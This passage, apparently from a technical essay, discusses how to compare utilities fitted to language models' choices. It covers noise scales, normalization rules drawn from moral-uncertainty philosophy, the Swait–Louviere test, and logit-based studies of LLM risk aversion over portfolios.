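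The amount of money used as the unit also matters, because extra money usually adds less and less utility. Suppose $100,000 has a utility of 2.4 for Model 1 and 5 for Model 2. With $100,000 as the unit, the park is worth 0.83 to Model 1 and 0.80 to Model 2, so the order reverses again.

In a comment on Stuart Armstrong's blog post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a reader proposes giving $1 the same value in every utility function. The reader argues that real decisions mostly concern small changes, so the unit shouldn't depend on remote extremes. The reader concedes that this rule can give absurd results for a utility function in which dollars have no value, and suggests using a broad basket of resources instead. A basket would also make a unit based on language models' choices less fragile, but it would work only if the basket as a whole had the same value to each model. A good can serve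 as a common unit when there is independent reason to think the models value it equally, and choice data alone don't provide that reason.

### Fixing the noise scale to the wrong value

An analyst can apply all of these rules after the fit by rescaling the estimated utilities. Problems arise when the analyst fixes both the range of the utilities and the noise scale before the fit, as Chen and Liu show with a simulation in *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*.

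They simulated a decision-maker choosing between lotteries with prizes of up to $100,000. The true utility function rose from 0 to 1 with diminishing returns, and the true noise scale was 10. They then estimated the utilities at 50 prize levels three times, first estimating the noise scale as well, then fixing it at 1, then fixing it at 100. They kept the 0-to-1 range in all three fits. They used between 50 and 5,000 comparisons and averaged the results over 30 runs.

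When the noise scale was estimated, the error fell toward zero as the number of comparisons grew. When it was fixed at 1 or 100, the error depended heavily on the value chosen and barely changed with more data. Chen and Liu conclude that analysts should estimate the noise scale unless they have good information about the noise.

Chen and Liu measure the error in noise units, and the true utilities span 0.1 of a unit. A fit with a range of 1 and a noise scale of 1 makes them span a full unit, so the error at the top prize is always 0.9. With a noise scale of 100, the span is 0.01 and the error is always 0.09. The simulated decision-maker would pick a guaranteed $100,000 over nothing only 52.5% of the time, whereas the fit with a noise scale of 1 implies 73% and the fit with 100 implies 50.2%. More data can't correct these errors, because fixing both the range and the noise scale rules out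 the true span.

The error comes from fixing the unit twice, so the simulation isn't evidence against the usual practice of setting s = 1 without limiting the range of the utilities. A study of language models would make the same mistake if it confined utilities to a range of 0 to 1 during the fit and also set s = 1. The error would be largest for the most consistent models, because a gap of 1 noise unit implies that a model picks its favorite outcome over its least favorite only 73% of the time.

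But estimating the noise scale doesn't make the data more informative. In another of their tests, with 200 prize levels, the largest error after 1,000 comparisons was still about 0.15 noise units even with well-designed questions, which is more than the whole true range of 0.1. Their simulated decision-maker is far noisier than most language models, so language models may need a different number of questions.

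### What lotteries add

A lottery can reveal a ratio of utility gaps, as the previous section described. In the example, a researcher could offer each model a choice between $10,000 for certain and a lottery that gives the park with probability p and the museum fire otherwise. If the models maximize expected utility, Model 1 will switch to the lottery at p = 2.3/2.5 = 92% and Model 2 at p = 2.5/5.5 ≈ 45%. These probabilities are the models' utilities for $10,000 on the 0-to-1 range.

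Lotteries thus let us check the fit. The values 0.92 and 0.45 came from choice frequencies and the logistic formula, while the switching points come from the probabilities in the lottery. If the switching points differ from those the fitted values predict, either the formula is wrong or the model doesn't maximize expected utility. If they match, we have more reason to treat the ratios of gaps as real features of the model's preferences.

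Choices between lotteries still leave the zero and unit of a utility scale arbitrary, for people as well as for language models. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give the example of Alice, choosing between coffee and tea, and Bob, choosing between beer and vodka. Even if both satisfy the standard axioms for choice under risk, their utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that the difference in utility between Alice's options is twice as large as the difference between Bob's.

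Lotteries may also add less in practice than in theory. They make the steps between utilities identifiable, but in Helzner's simulations, including lotteries with stated probabilities narrowed the uncertainty intervals for those steps by less than 1% compared with the same number of choices without lotteries. Helzner did not choose the lotteries to be as informative as possible, and questions aimed at a model's switching point would probably narrow the intervals more.

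### The problem of comparing different agents

Philosophers and economists have debated for over a century how to compare utilities between agents, such as whether one person's gain outweighs another's loss. *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* summarizes a skeptical argument by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who takes utility to be only an index of an option's place in a preference ranking. He argues that if well-being consists of satisfied preferences, there is no morally acceptable way to compare it between people. Since nearly all moral views need such comparisons, either those views fail or well-being is something other than satisfied preferences.

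The same mathematical problem comes up when a person is unsure which moral theory is true. One proposal is to score each option under every theory, weight the scores by the probability of each theory, and choose the option with the highest total. This only works if the scores share a unit. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) points out that if one theory uses "utils" and another uses "micro-utils", the second will get undue weight.

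Armstrong's post shows how badly unscaled sums can go wrong. An agent can create one person or a thousand people in an otherwise empty universe, and is unsure whether average or total well-being matters. Total utilitarianism dominates the sum even if the agent thinks it very unlikely, because its numbers are larger. Armstrong then adds a theory that doubles average well-being once for each person who exists. If the agent can create ten thousand people, the multiplier is about 10 to the power of 3,010, so this theory determines the choice at almost any probability.

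Anchors don't solve the problem, because two anchors that both look reasonable can favor opposite theories. Cotton-Barratt and his coauthors consider making average and total utilitarianism agree about worlds with one person. In a world of billions, the stakes are then enormous for total utilitarianism and tiny for average utilitarianism, so total utilitarianism dominates. If the two theories agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people instead, average utilitarianism dominates.

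### The case for equal variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose that equally probable theories should have equal influence, and they ask which scaling rule achieves this. They compare rules based on the range, the distance from the mean to the maximum, the distance from the minimum to the mean, and several measures of spread. They tentatively conclude that it is best to equalize the variance, which amounts to standardizing.

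They reject the two rules that use the mean and one extreme because each rule favors one of two mirror-image theories. A theory with a few terrible options and a theory with a few wonderful ones should count equally, but one of them always gets more weight. In the four-outcome example, the choice between these rules changes which model has the higher utility for the park. Dividing by the distance from the mean to the maximum gives the park 1.70 for Model 1 and 1.28 for Model 2, while dividing by the distance from the minimum to the mean gives 1.51 and 1.68.

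Their argument against the range rule uses the example of Sophie, who must decide whether to lie to a murderer to save her family. She gives 1% probability to an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% to a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. The range rule makes a lie as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony on the utilitarian one, so Sophie must not lie.

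The range rule gives the absolutist theory too much influence, because that theory puts nearly every option at one of its two extremes and so its full range is at stake in almost every decision. Equalizing the variance reduces this advantage. Suppose one theory puts half of 100 options at 0 and half at 1, and another puts 98 options at 0, one at 1 and one at −1. Their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.14. After standardizing, the second theory's range is about seven times as wide as the first's.

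They also give two formal arguments. One treats a theory's scores for n options as a point in n-dimensional space. A theory that scores all options equally has no influence on decisions, so the distance from a theory to the nearest such flat theory measures its say. The nearest flat theory gives every option the mean score, which makes the distance

√((u₁ − m)² + … + (uₙ − m)²),

where m is the mean. For a fixed number of options, this is proportional to the standard deviation. In noise units, the distance is 2.18 for Model 1 and 4.02 for Model 2, so Model 2 would have almost twice the say if someone added the two models' utilities together. The argument depends on using ordinary distance. If we measure distance by the largest difference on any single option instead, equal say requires equal ranges.

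Their other argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose we slightly raise the probability of one theory without knowing how probable the others are. The theories have equal say if this raises the chosen option's expected score on that theory's scale by the same amount, whichever theory we pick. Only variance normalization satisfies this condition. If we count only how often the extra probability changes the decision, and ignore how much the change matters, we should instead equalize the average absolute difference in score between pairs of options.

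AI researchers have used the rule to combine moral theories. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) describes a system that divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation over a representative set of actions before adding them up.

### Objections to equal variance

For comparing language models, the most important objection is that equal say is a standard of fairness, not a measurement. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge this. They distinguish between claiming that theories really have equal spreads and scaling them equally to reach a decision, and they disagree among themselves about whether equal say is relevant to the claim about spreads. They also discuss the reply that some theories have higher stakes than others, and that nobody can be unfair to a theory.

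That reply is persuasive when the question is which model cares more. One language model might have strong preferences about nearly everything on a list, while another is close to indifferent. Standardizing removes this difference by giving both a spread of 1. It can still show that parks take up a larger share of one model's total spread than of another's. The argument for equal variance is much stronger if someone is deciding for several models and wants to give each the same influence.

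The rule also needs a set of options and a weight for each. Cotton-Barratt and his coauthors reject scaling separately within each decision, because it can lead to choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A in three successive choices. They prefer to scale across all the decisions an agent might face, weighted by the agent's prior probabilities before any evidence, though they admit this is much harder. Researchers who standardize a language model's utilities over a list they wrote themselves use neither version, and the list takes the place of the prior.

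Armstrong, who worked on these rules with the same three philosophers, thinks less highly of the variance. Adding an exact copy of an existing option changes the result under every rule he considers except the range, just as the extra parks did above. He also shows that the variance is sensitive to irrelevant information. Suppose a utility function's only stakes lie in one situation, where the agent picks between options worth 0 and 1. The standard deviation over the two policies is 0.5. Now suppose the agent will first learn whether a distant star is slightly redder or slightly bluer, each equally likely. The agent can choose differently in each case, so there are four policies, with expected values of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The range is still 1, but the standard deviation falls to 0.35, so standardizing gives this utility function 41% more weight relative to one whose stakes lie elsewhere.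 Armstrong calls the range rule the dumbest of the rules but finds that it has the best formal properties.

In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) objects to a class of methods that avoid comparing theories directly. He describes an agent who starts out thinking two theories equally likely and will soon see evidence that slightly favors one of them. Whichever theory the evidence favors, the agent will face a choice between two options. The favored theory scores them 5 and 4, and the other theory scores them 1 and 4. If the agent rescales each theory's scores to have equal variance across these two options, the one-point difference counts as much as the three-point difference, so the agent follows the slightly more probable theory and takes the first option.

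Before the evidence arrives, however, this plan is worse on both theories than always taking the second option. If the evidence shifts the probabilities from 50% to 50% plus e, where e is below 25%, the plan's expected score on each theory is 3 + 4e, which is less than the 4 from always taking the second option. Scaling across both possible choices would avoid the problem in this case, because the two theories are symmetric overall, but Gustafsson argues that the problem extends to variance normalization more generally. The problem arises when the rule is used to make decisions, and it doesn't affect standardized utilities that only describe a model.

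### A defense of noise units

Noise units have a philosophical defense. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth suggested comparing people's utilities by counting just noticeable differences, the smallest changes a person can detect. Argenziano and Gilboa develop this idea in a model where person i prefers x to y only if uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y) exceeds a threshold δᵢ. Dividing each person's utilities by their threshold gives everyone the same unit and requires only their choices.

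They prove that if society follows a person's preferences whenever only that person's situation changes, it must maximize a sum of utilities in which each person's weight is 1/δᵢ, so people who make finer distinctions get more weight. They think this often matches moral intuition. For example, a disabled person notices every extra 100 meters between a parking spot and the door, while others may not, so the disabled person should get the nearer spot. They concede that the rule gives counterintuitive results in other cases.

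Psychologists usually define a just noticeable difference as one that a person identifies correctly 75% of the time. Under the logistic formula, this is a gap of ln 3, or 1.10 noise units. The park is therefore 1.8 noticeable steps above no change for Model 1 and 3.6 for Model 2. If these steps are the right common unit, Model 2 does value the park more, and a model that chooses consistently cares more than one that wavers.

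The argument is plausible for people because a threshold of perception seems to be part of how a person experiences the world. But a language model's users can change its noise scale. When the model answers with a single letter, halving the sampling temperature doubles the model's weight, even though its logits stay the same.

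## How studies of human choice separate tastes from consistency

Researchers in marketing, transport and health economics faced this problem in studies of human choice long before anyone fitted utilities to language models. They usually describe each option by its attributes, such as the price and duration of a train journey, and fit a coefficient to each one. The coefficient is the utility that one more dollar or minute adds. The coefficients describe a group's tastes, but like fitted utilities, they also depend on the noise scale.

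*Statistical Testing*, a textbook chapter from Sawtooth Software, gives an example in which Poles and Belgians have the same preferences but the Poles answer more consistently. As a result, the Polish coefficients are all further from zero than the Belgian ones. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a test for this situation in 1993, and it applies to language models with little change.

### The Swait–Louviere test

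If two groups share the same tastes β and have noise scales s₁ and s₂, their fitted coefficients are β/s₁ and β/s₂. Every coefficient in the second group is s₁/s₂ times its counterpart in the first. *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory* (Hensher, Louviere and Swait, 1999) defines equal tastes by this proportionality. It suggests plotting one group's coefficients against the other's as a quick check. If the tastes are equal, the points should fall near a straight line through the origin.

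The test itself compares the log-likelihoods (LL) of several fits.

1. Fit each group alone, which gives LL₁ and LL₂.
2. Fit both groups together with one set of coefficients, but multiply the second group's by a positive number λ that the program also estimates. This gives LL_λ.
3. Compute A = 2(LL₁ + LL₂ − LL_λ). If A is larger than chance would plausibly produce, conclude that the tastes differ and stop.
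4. Otherwise, fit both groups again with λ fixed at 1, which gives LL_P, and compute B = 2(LL_λ − LL_P). If B is too large, conclude that the noise scales differ.

The analyst judges whether A or B is too large by comparing each with a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the difference in free parameters between the two fits being compared. With K coefficients, the separate fits have 2K parameters, the fit with common tastes and a free λ has K + 1, and the fit with λ = 1 has K. So A has 2K − (K + 1) = K − 1 degrees of freedom, as Hensher and colleagues also find, and B has one. Sawtooth Software gives K + 1 for A, which is the number of parameters in the second step. Using that number makes the test too lenient.

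The order of the steps matters because, if the tastes differ, no single λ relates the two groups, and it makes little sense to ask whether λ equals 1. The procedure therefore cannot show that two groups differ in both tastes and noise.

### An example with three language models

In studies of language models, each outcome usually has its own utility, so utility gaps take the place of coefficients. Suppose three models each choose 400 times between a kayak and nothing, 400 times between a car and nothing, and 400 times between a house and nothing. The table shows how often each model picks each item, with the utility gap in noise units in parentheses.

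| Good offered against nothing | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kayak | 249 (0.5) | 352 (2) | 352 (2) |
| Car | 292 (1.0) | 393 (4) | 292 (1) |
| House | 327 (1.5) | 399 (6) | 399 (6) |

Model 2's gaps are four times Model 1's. A common fit with λ = 4 predicts both models' choices almost as well as two separate fits, so A is close to zero. With three gaps, A has two degrees of freedom and would have to exceed 5.99 to reject equal tastes at the 5% level. Since it doesn't, we can test whether the noise scales are equal. Forcing λ to equal 1 gives a B of more than 290, far above the threshold of 3.84, so the two models clearly differ in scale.

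For Models 1 and 3, the best common fit has a λ of about 2.9. It gives gaps of 0.65, 0.43 and 1.63 for Model 1 and 1.9, 1.2 and 4.7 for Model 3, which match neither model well. A is about 38, so the test rejects equal tastes. That rejection is correct if the random-utility model holds, because Model 3 values the kayak above the car and Model 1 does the opposite.

The error in the degrees of freedom would matter in a smaller study. If the choice frequencies stayed the same, rejecting equal tastes for Models 1 and 3 would take about 60 answers per pair with the correct two degrees of freedom, but about 100 with the mistaken four.

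For Models 1 and 2, λ = 4 could mean that Model 1 is noisier, but it could also mean that Model 2's preferences are four times as strong. The test separates *relative* tastes from overall scale, but it can't divide that scale into strength of preference and noise.

### What the test has found in people

According to Hensher and colleagues, researchers had run the test more than a dozen times by 1999, on data collected in different ways, places and periods, with few serious rejections. Morikawa compared Dutch travelers' actual choices between rail and car with their graded comparisons of hypothetical trips. The coefficients from the hypothetical trips were proportional to those from the actual choices but 0.27 times as large, which implies that the noise scale was about 3.7 times as large for the hypothetical trips. Hensher and colleagues also cite a review of published differences in taste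 between groups, products and contexts, which concluded that many of them were probably differences only in noise.

That should worry anyone who reads a table of raw utility gaps for several language models. But two of the three authors invented the test, and when samples are small, failing to reject equal tastes is weak evidence that tastes are equal.

The test can also mislead when one group answers at random. Suppose a fourth language model picks each good over nothing exactly half the time. Its gaps are all zero, which is Model 1's list multiplied by a λ of zero, so the test can't reject equal tastes even though the fourth model has shown no preference.

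Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, ran 5,000 simulations with one group that had real tastes and another that chose at random. They confirmed that an analyst who lets the scale vary can wrongly conclude that the groups have the same preferences. They recommend reporting the rescaled coefficients for every group to show whether each group's preferences are distinguishable from zero. In their examples, the risk of misreading depended more on how precisely λ was estimated than on its size.

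### Letting scale vary from person to person

The Swait–Louviere test compares groups the analyst defined in advance. A more ambitious approach gives each person their own noise scale and estimates how much that scale varies across people.

Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, compared several models of how people differ. In the mixed logit model, person n's coefficients are β + η_n, where β is the average and η_n is a personal deviation, usually drawn from a normal distribution. In a pure scale model, the coefficients are λ_nβ, so everyone has the same relative tastes and only the multiplier λ_n differs. The generalized model includes both kinds of variation. With ten attributes, a mixed logit with correlated tastes needs 55 variances and covariances to describe the deviations, while the scale model needs only one number to describe the spread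 of λ_n.

Fiebig and colleagues fitted these models to ten data sets, covering choices about medical tests, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. Under two criteria that penalize extra parameters, a model with varying scale beat the mixed logit in every data set. The generalized model was best in seven and the pure scale model in three. Allowing scale to vary helped describe both people who decided almost entirely on one attribute and people whose choices looked nearly random. Scale variation accounted for a larger share of the improvement in fit for medical tests and phones than for pizza, holidays and charge cards. The researchers tentatively suggest that scale variation matters more when the options are complex.

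Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that a better fit from adding a separate scale λ_n for each person is not strong evidence that people differ in consistency. The data identify only the product of scale and taste. A mixed logit whose coefficients can be correlated already allows for differences in scale, because a person with less noise has larger coefficients on everything. Adding λ_n changes the shape of the distribution of coefficients, and the new shape may fit better for reasons unrelated to noise.

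They demonstrate this with 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark, who chose between routes that differed in travel time and cost. When the coefficients followed a normal distribution, adding a random scale raised the log-likelihood by 307, a large gain for one extra parameter. When the coefficients were lognormal, it rose by only 3, which they attributed to simulation error. A lognormal multiplier times a lognormal coefficient is another lognormal, so a random scale can't change the shape of the distribution. An analyst who ran only the first comparison could have concluded that people differed greatly in consistency.

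Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, illustrate the problem with an example about efficient appliances. People who respond strongly to rebates may also respond strongly to cheap financing, which makes the two coefficients positively correlated. People who dislike borrowing may prefer rebates, which lowers the correlation. Differences in scale, meaning how consistently people choose, raise it. If the estimated correlation is 0.3, the choices don't show how much each cause contributed. A model that allows only for differences in scale will attribute as much of the correlation as it can to scale.

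The objection is convincing, and Fiebig and colleagues themselves note that varying scale is observationally equivalent to scaling all of a person's coefficients up or down together. Their results show that a common multiplier efficiently summarizes many differences between people, but not that it measures noise.

Hess and Rose say their objection doesn't apply to tests like Swait and Louviere's, in which scale depends on something the analyst observes, such as which group a person belongs to. They add that such tests can still mistake unmodeled differences in taste for differences in scale. An analyst comparing two language models always knows which model gave each answer, but the ambiguity in λ = 4 remains.

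### When some comparisons are harder than others

All of these methods give each chooser a single noise scale for every question. The models of comparison difficulty in *Is Complexity the Problem?* drop this assumption and let the noise depend on the pair:

P(X over Y) = F((u_X − u_Y)/c(X, Y)),

where F is an increasing function and c(X, Y) is the difficulty of comparing X with Y. The Gaussian formula is a restricted version, in which c(X, Y) is the square root in the denominator. It lets some outcomes be noisier than others, but it can't make one particular pair hard when both of its outcomes are easy to compare with everything else.

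Pair-specific noise can make the Swait–Louviere test wrongly reject equal tastes when the models differ in which comparisons are noisier. Suppose Model 3 has the same utilities as Model 2, namely 2, 4 and 6, but has four times as much noise when comparing a car with nothing. Its gap for the car in noise units is then 4/4 = 1, which gives exactly the choices in the table. If Models 1 and 2 also had four times as much noise in that comparison, the factor would cancel and the three ratios would still be equal.

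We can distinguish the two explanations by also asking Model 3 to choose between the car and the kayak. If it has utilities of 2, 1 and 6 and a single noise scale, it will choose the kayak 73% of the time. If only the comparison between a car and nothing is hard, it will choose the car 88% of the time.

The general version of this check is strong stochastic transitivity. With a single noise scale, if a chooser picks X over Y and Y over Z at least half the time, it must pick X over Z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Hard comparisons can break this rule. In the second scenario, Model 3 picks the car over the kayak and the kayak over nothing each 88% of the time, but the car over nothing only 73% of the time.

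In human data, differences in taste between people can produce the same violation. *Is Complexity the Problem?* discusses an experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. Without the violation, the last figure would be at least 84%. These percentages could arise because chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, but they would also arise in the following population, where each person always makes the same choice from a given pair.

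| Share of people | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 58% | KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks |
| 23% | fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's |
| 16% | fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's |

The paper develops a statistical test for whether a mixture of people, each free of pair-specific difficulty, could have produced the pooled choices. In both of its experiments, one on snacks and one on judging the similarity of images, mixed tastes alone explain the violations well. But no such mixture can produce certain patterns, such as people choosing A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 60% of the time.

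Even a correct measure of noise doesn't show how good the choices are. Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Choice Difficulty*, study a chooser who receives imperfect information about two options and picks the one that looks better. They prove that the randomness of the choices, the chooser's confidence and the expected utility of what it picks are in general unrelated, so how two situations rank on any two of these doesn't determine how they rank on the third. For instance, a chooser with no information always picks the option that is better on average. Its choices are perfectly consistent, but it may do worse than a chooser whose choices vary because it has some noisy information. So a language model may answer consistently without having understood the options well.

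### What carries over to language models

The Danish travelers made at most eight choices each, so the analysts had to assume a distribution of tastes across people. A language model can answer thousands of questions, so a researcher can fit utilities to each model separately and compare the results. This largely avoids the dispute over random scale, though it would return if someone pooled many language models and estimated how λ varies among them.

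Asking a language model the same questions repeatedly also gives a precise choice frequency for every pair from a single chooser. Tests of pair-specific noise need these data, which are rarely feasible to collect from people. The data don't entirely rule out mixed tastes, since Chawla and colleagues found signs that one language model may switch between several rankings.

The noise has a different meaning for language models, though. In studies of people, it includes everything that affects a choice but is missing from the researcher's model. Hensher and colleagues point out that choices would look random to the researcher even if consumers were deterministic. When a researcher sends a language model the same prompt 100 times, no omitted feature of the question varies between trials, so the noise comes mostly from the random sampling of tokens.

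*From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports a study in which a language model made a purchase decision about Pampers diapers 1,000 times at each price. The study recorded each choice and the probability that the model assigned to it. Averaged over prices, the variance was 0.1109 for the choices and 0.0046 for the probabilities. If each choice was a random draw with the recorded probability, about 96% of the variance in the choices came from that draw. Using the probabilities would then give the same precision with about one twenty-fourth as many runs.

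The Swait–Louviere test can mislead when there are too few answers or very many. In the three-pair example, twenty answers per pair would usually be too few to tell Model 1's tastes from Model 3's. There is also a 95% chance that Model 2 would pick the house all twenty times, in which case that gap would have no finite best fit and the chi-square thresholds would be unreliable. With enough answers, however, the test will reject equal tastes over trivial differences. If Model 2's gap for the car were 3.6 instead of 4, roughly 9,000 answers per pair would be enough to reject equal tastes. Researchers should therefore report how far the gaps are from proportional as well as whether the test rejects proportionality.

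Hensher and colleagues exclude constants attached to particular options from the test, because these constants can differ between data sources even when tastes are the same. The equivalent for a language model is a tendency to answer "A", so each model should have its own position term in every fit. This leaves the degrees of freedom unchanged.

To learn where differences in scale come from, Hess and Rose recommend using information other than the choices themselves, such as a separate measure of how engaged respondents were with a survey. With a language model, researchers can change part of the noise directly.

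## Experiments in which a model's choice noise is observed or set

Unlike a researcher studying a shopper, who sees only purchases, a researcher running a language model can also record its logits and set its temperature τ. Experiments that do this can observe or control much of the choice noise, but they don't fully solve the problem of scale, because nothing fixes how many logits correspond to one unit of utility.

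### What logits and temperature determine

Suppose a language model must answer A or B, and its logits for the two labels are z_A and z_B. If we set aside all other answers, the softmax rule, which converts logits into probabilities, gives

P(A over B) = e^(z_A/τ)/(e^(z_A/τ) + e^(z_B/τ)) = Λ((z_A − z_B)/τ).

To connect logits to preferences, Buchanan and Foster assume that each logit is a rescaled utility, z = κV + ζ. Here V is the utility of the option, κ is a positive number that converts utility into logits, and ζ is a constant that both labels share. The constant cancels, which leaves

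log-odds of A over B = κ(V_A − V_B)/τ.

The noise scale is therefore s = τ/κ. Once an analyst has fixed the unit of V, the choices determine the ratio κ/τ but not κ or τ separately. If the analyst also knows τ, multiplying the ratio by τ gives κ.

Reading the logits gives κ(V_A − V_B) without sampling. But a large value could still come from either strong preferences or a large κ, which takes the place of 1/s.

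At τ = 0 the model always outputs the token with the highest logit, so its choices show only the order of the options. A researcher who can read the logits can still see the sizes of the gaps between them.

When a model reasons before answering, its final logits depend on the reasoning it sampled. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* proves that averaging the answer probabilities over many runs gives the same result as counting the answers, if τ is 1 and the model can sample from its full vocabulary. The same is not true of averaging the logits. Suppose half of a model's reasoning texts lead to a 99% probability of A and half to 50%. The average probability is 74.5%, or log-odds of 1.1, but the average log-odds are 2.3. The "logit gap" of a reasoning model therefore depends on whether the researcher averages probabilities or logits.

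### Twelve models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster fix the unit of utility by assuming a particular utility function for investments:

V = μ − βR, where R = μ² + σ².

Here μ is a portfolio's expected return in percent and σ is the standard deviation of its return, a measure of risk. V is measured in percentage points of expected return, a unit with the same weaknesses as money. β measures risk aversion. It is positive if the model gives up some expected return to avoid risk and zero if risk does not affect V.

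Buchanan and Foster tested seven open-weight models, whose logits anyone can read, and five proprietary ones. The portfolios came from a grid of 170, with returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. An algorithm selected informative pairs, leaving out those in which one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. The models saw each pair in both orders, which Buchanan and Foster call mirrored menus, and answered with a single letter and no reasoning.

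For the open-weight models, they corrected each logit gap for position by averaging over the two orders. They then fitted a straight-line relationship to 680 of these corrected gaps, written Δz:

Δz = θ₁Δμ + θ₂ΔR, so κ = θ₁ and β = −θ₂/θ₁,

where Δ marks the difference between the two portfolios. These models needed no repeated questions, because the same prompt always gives the same logits. The scatter around the line comes from the formula's failure to describe the model's preferences exactly.

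For the proprietary models, they asked about 400 pairs, 20 times in each order, and fitted

P(A over B) = Λ(a + γ₁Δμ + γ₂ΔR),

where a absorbs a general preference for the letter A, γ₁ = κ/τ and γ₂ = −κβ/τ. The ratio −γ₂/γ₁ gives β whatever the temperature, but recovering κ requires knowing τ, which they set to 1.

All twelve models were risk-averse. Estimates of β ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B), less than a fourfold spread. Estimates of κ ranged from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 (8B) to 1.482 for Gemma 4 (31B), a 38-fold spread. When two portfolios differ by five units of utility, the log-odds of picking the better one are 5 × 0.039 ≈ 0.19 for Llama and 5 × 1.482 ≈ 7.4 for Gemma, so Llama would pick it about 55% of the time and Gemma 99.9%.

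Both models ran at the same temperature, so the sampling setting doesn't explain this difference. But raising Gemma's temperature to 38 would make its odds of choosing A over B respond to returns about as weakly as Llama's do at a temperature of 1.

The spread in β is easier to interpret. When the standard deviation of a portfolio with a 10% return rises from 30% to 31%, the fitted values imply that about 0.2 extra percentage points of return would offset the increase for Qwen 3 (8B), compared with about 0.9 for Ministral.

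Such differences in β can reverse a choice. Suppose the choice is between a portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation, and a safer one with a 6% return and a 20% standard deviation. The fitted values give the following predictions.

| Model | Utility of the risky portfolio minus the safer one | Predicted share choosing the risky one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 2.3 | 67% |
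| Ministral 3 (8B) | −2.4 | 44% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.5 | 90% |

Gemma has the smallest utility gap, measured in points of return, but the most lopsided choices. Qwen's and Ministral's gaps are almost equal, yet Ministral's choices are much closer to an even split than Qwen's.

The values of κ are safest to compare among the open-weight models. A model's true log-odds scatter around the fitted formula, and a logistic fit that ignores this scatter tends to shrink both coefficients, whereas a straight-line fit to the logits does not. The 38-fold spread isn't affected, because the models with the highest and lowest κ are both open-weight.

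### What the risk-aversion ratio depends on

Doubling all of a model's logits would double θ₁ and θ₂ but leave β unchanged. β is therefore scale-free, which makes it a much better basis for comparing models than κ. But it is meaningful only if the quadratic formula roughly describes the model's preferences, κ is the same for every prompt, and the return coefficient θ₁ is not close to zero.

Buchanan and Foster's second set of portfolio pairs, drawn at random from the same grid, tests the first two conditions. The scale κ rose by between 7% and 47% in the seven open-weight models, so it isn't a fixed property of a model even within one task. A likely reason is that the original pairs had larger differences in return and risk, and that logit gaps grow less than proportionally as utility gaps widen. The formula explained 48% to 71% of the variation, down from 89% to 98% for the original pairs.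 The ratio β was much more stable than the scale or the fit, changing by at most 12% in any model.

A constant κ is still an assumption, and without it, gaps from different prompts can't be compared in size even within one model. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a random-utility model in which each prompt has its own noise scale, so the unit of utility can differ between prompts. In the portfolio study, if κ were smaller for pairs with large differences in risk, the fitted β would be too low.

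Changing the prompt's wording had a larger effect. Buchanan and Foster asked the open-weight models about the same pairs in a compact format and in a version with more neutral verbs. In this table, β is in thousandths and κ is for the original wording.

| Model | κ | β, original wording | β, compact | β, neutral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.482 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.632 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
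| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.311 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.249 | 7.9 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.162 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.098 | **11.4** | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.039 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 5.8 |

Ministral is the most risk-averse of the seven models with the original wording, Gemma 2 with the compact wording, and Llama 3.1 (8B) with the neutral wording, so a claim about which model is most risk-averse holds only for a particular prompt. Standard errors from the delta method, a formula for the uncertainty of a ratio, are far too small to explain these changes.

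The two models with the smallest κ changed most between the original and compact wordings. Llama 3.1 (8B)'s risk coefficient θ₂ moved from about −0.00035 to nearly zero, and dividing by its tiny return coefficient turns this into a sixtyfold drop in β. The same change in θ₂ would have moved Gemma 4's β by only about 5%. A small κ makes a model's choices noisier and its β more sensitive to small changes in θ₂. The β of a model like Gemma 4 is therefore more trustworthy than that of Llama 3.1 (8B).

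When Buchanan and Foster told four models to explain their reasoning first, κ rose in all four, from 0.039 to 0.182 in Llama 3.1 (8B) and from 0.311 to 0.608 in Qwen 3 (8B). The spread in κ among the four narrowed from about eightfold to just over threefold. β rose in some models and fell in others, and Gemma 2 replaced Ministral as the most risk-averse. Results from single-token answers may therefore not carry over to models that reason, as most current ones do.

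### Position and added options

After Buchanan and Foster corrected for position, all twelve models always favored a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk than the alternative. The models did less well at ignoring features that shouldn't matter.

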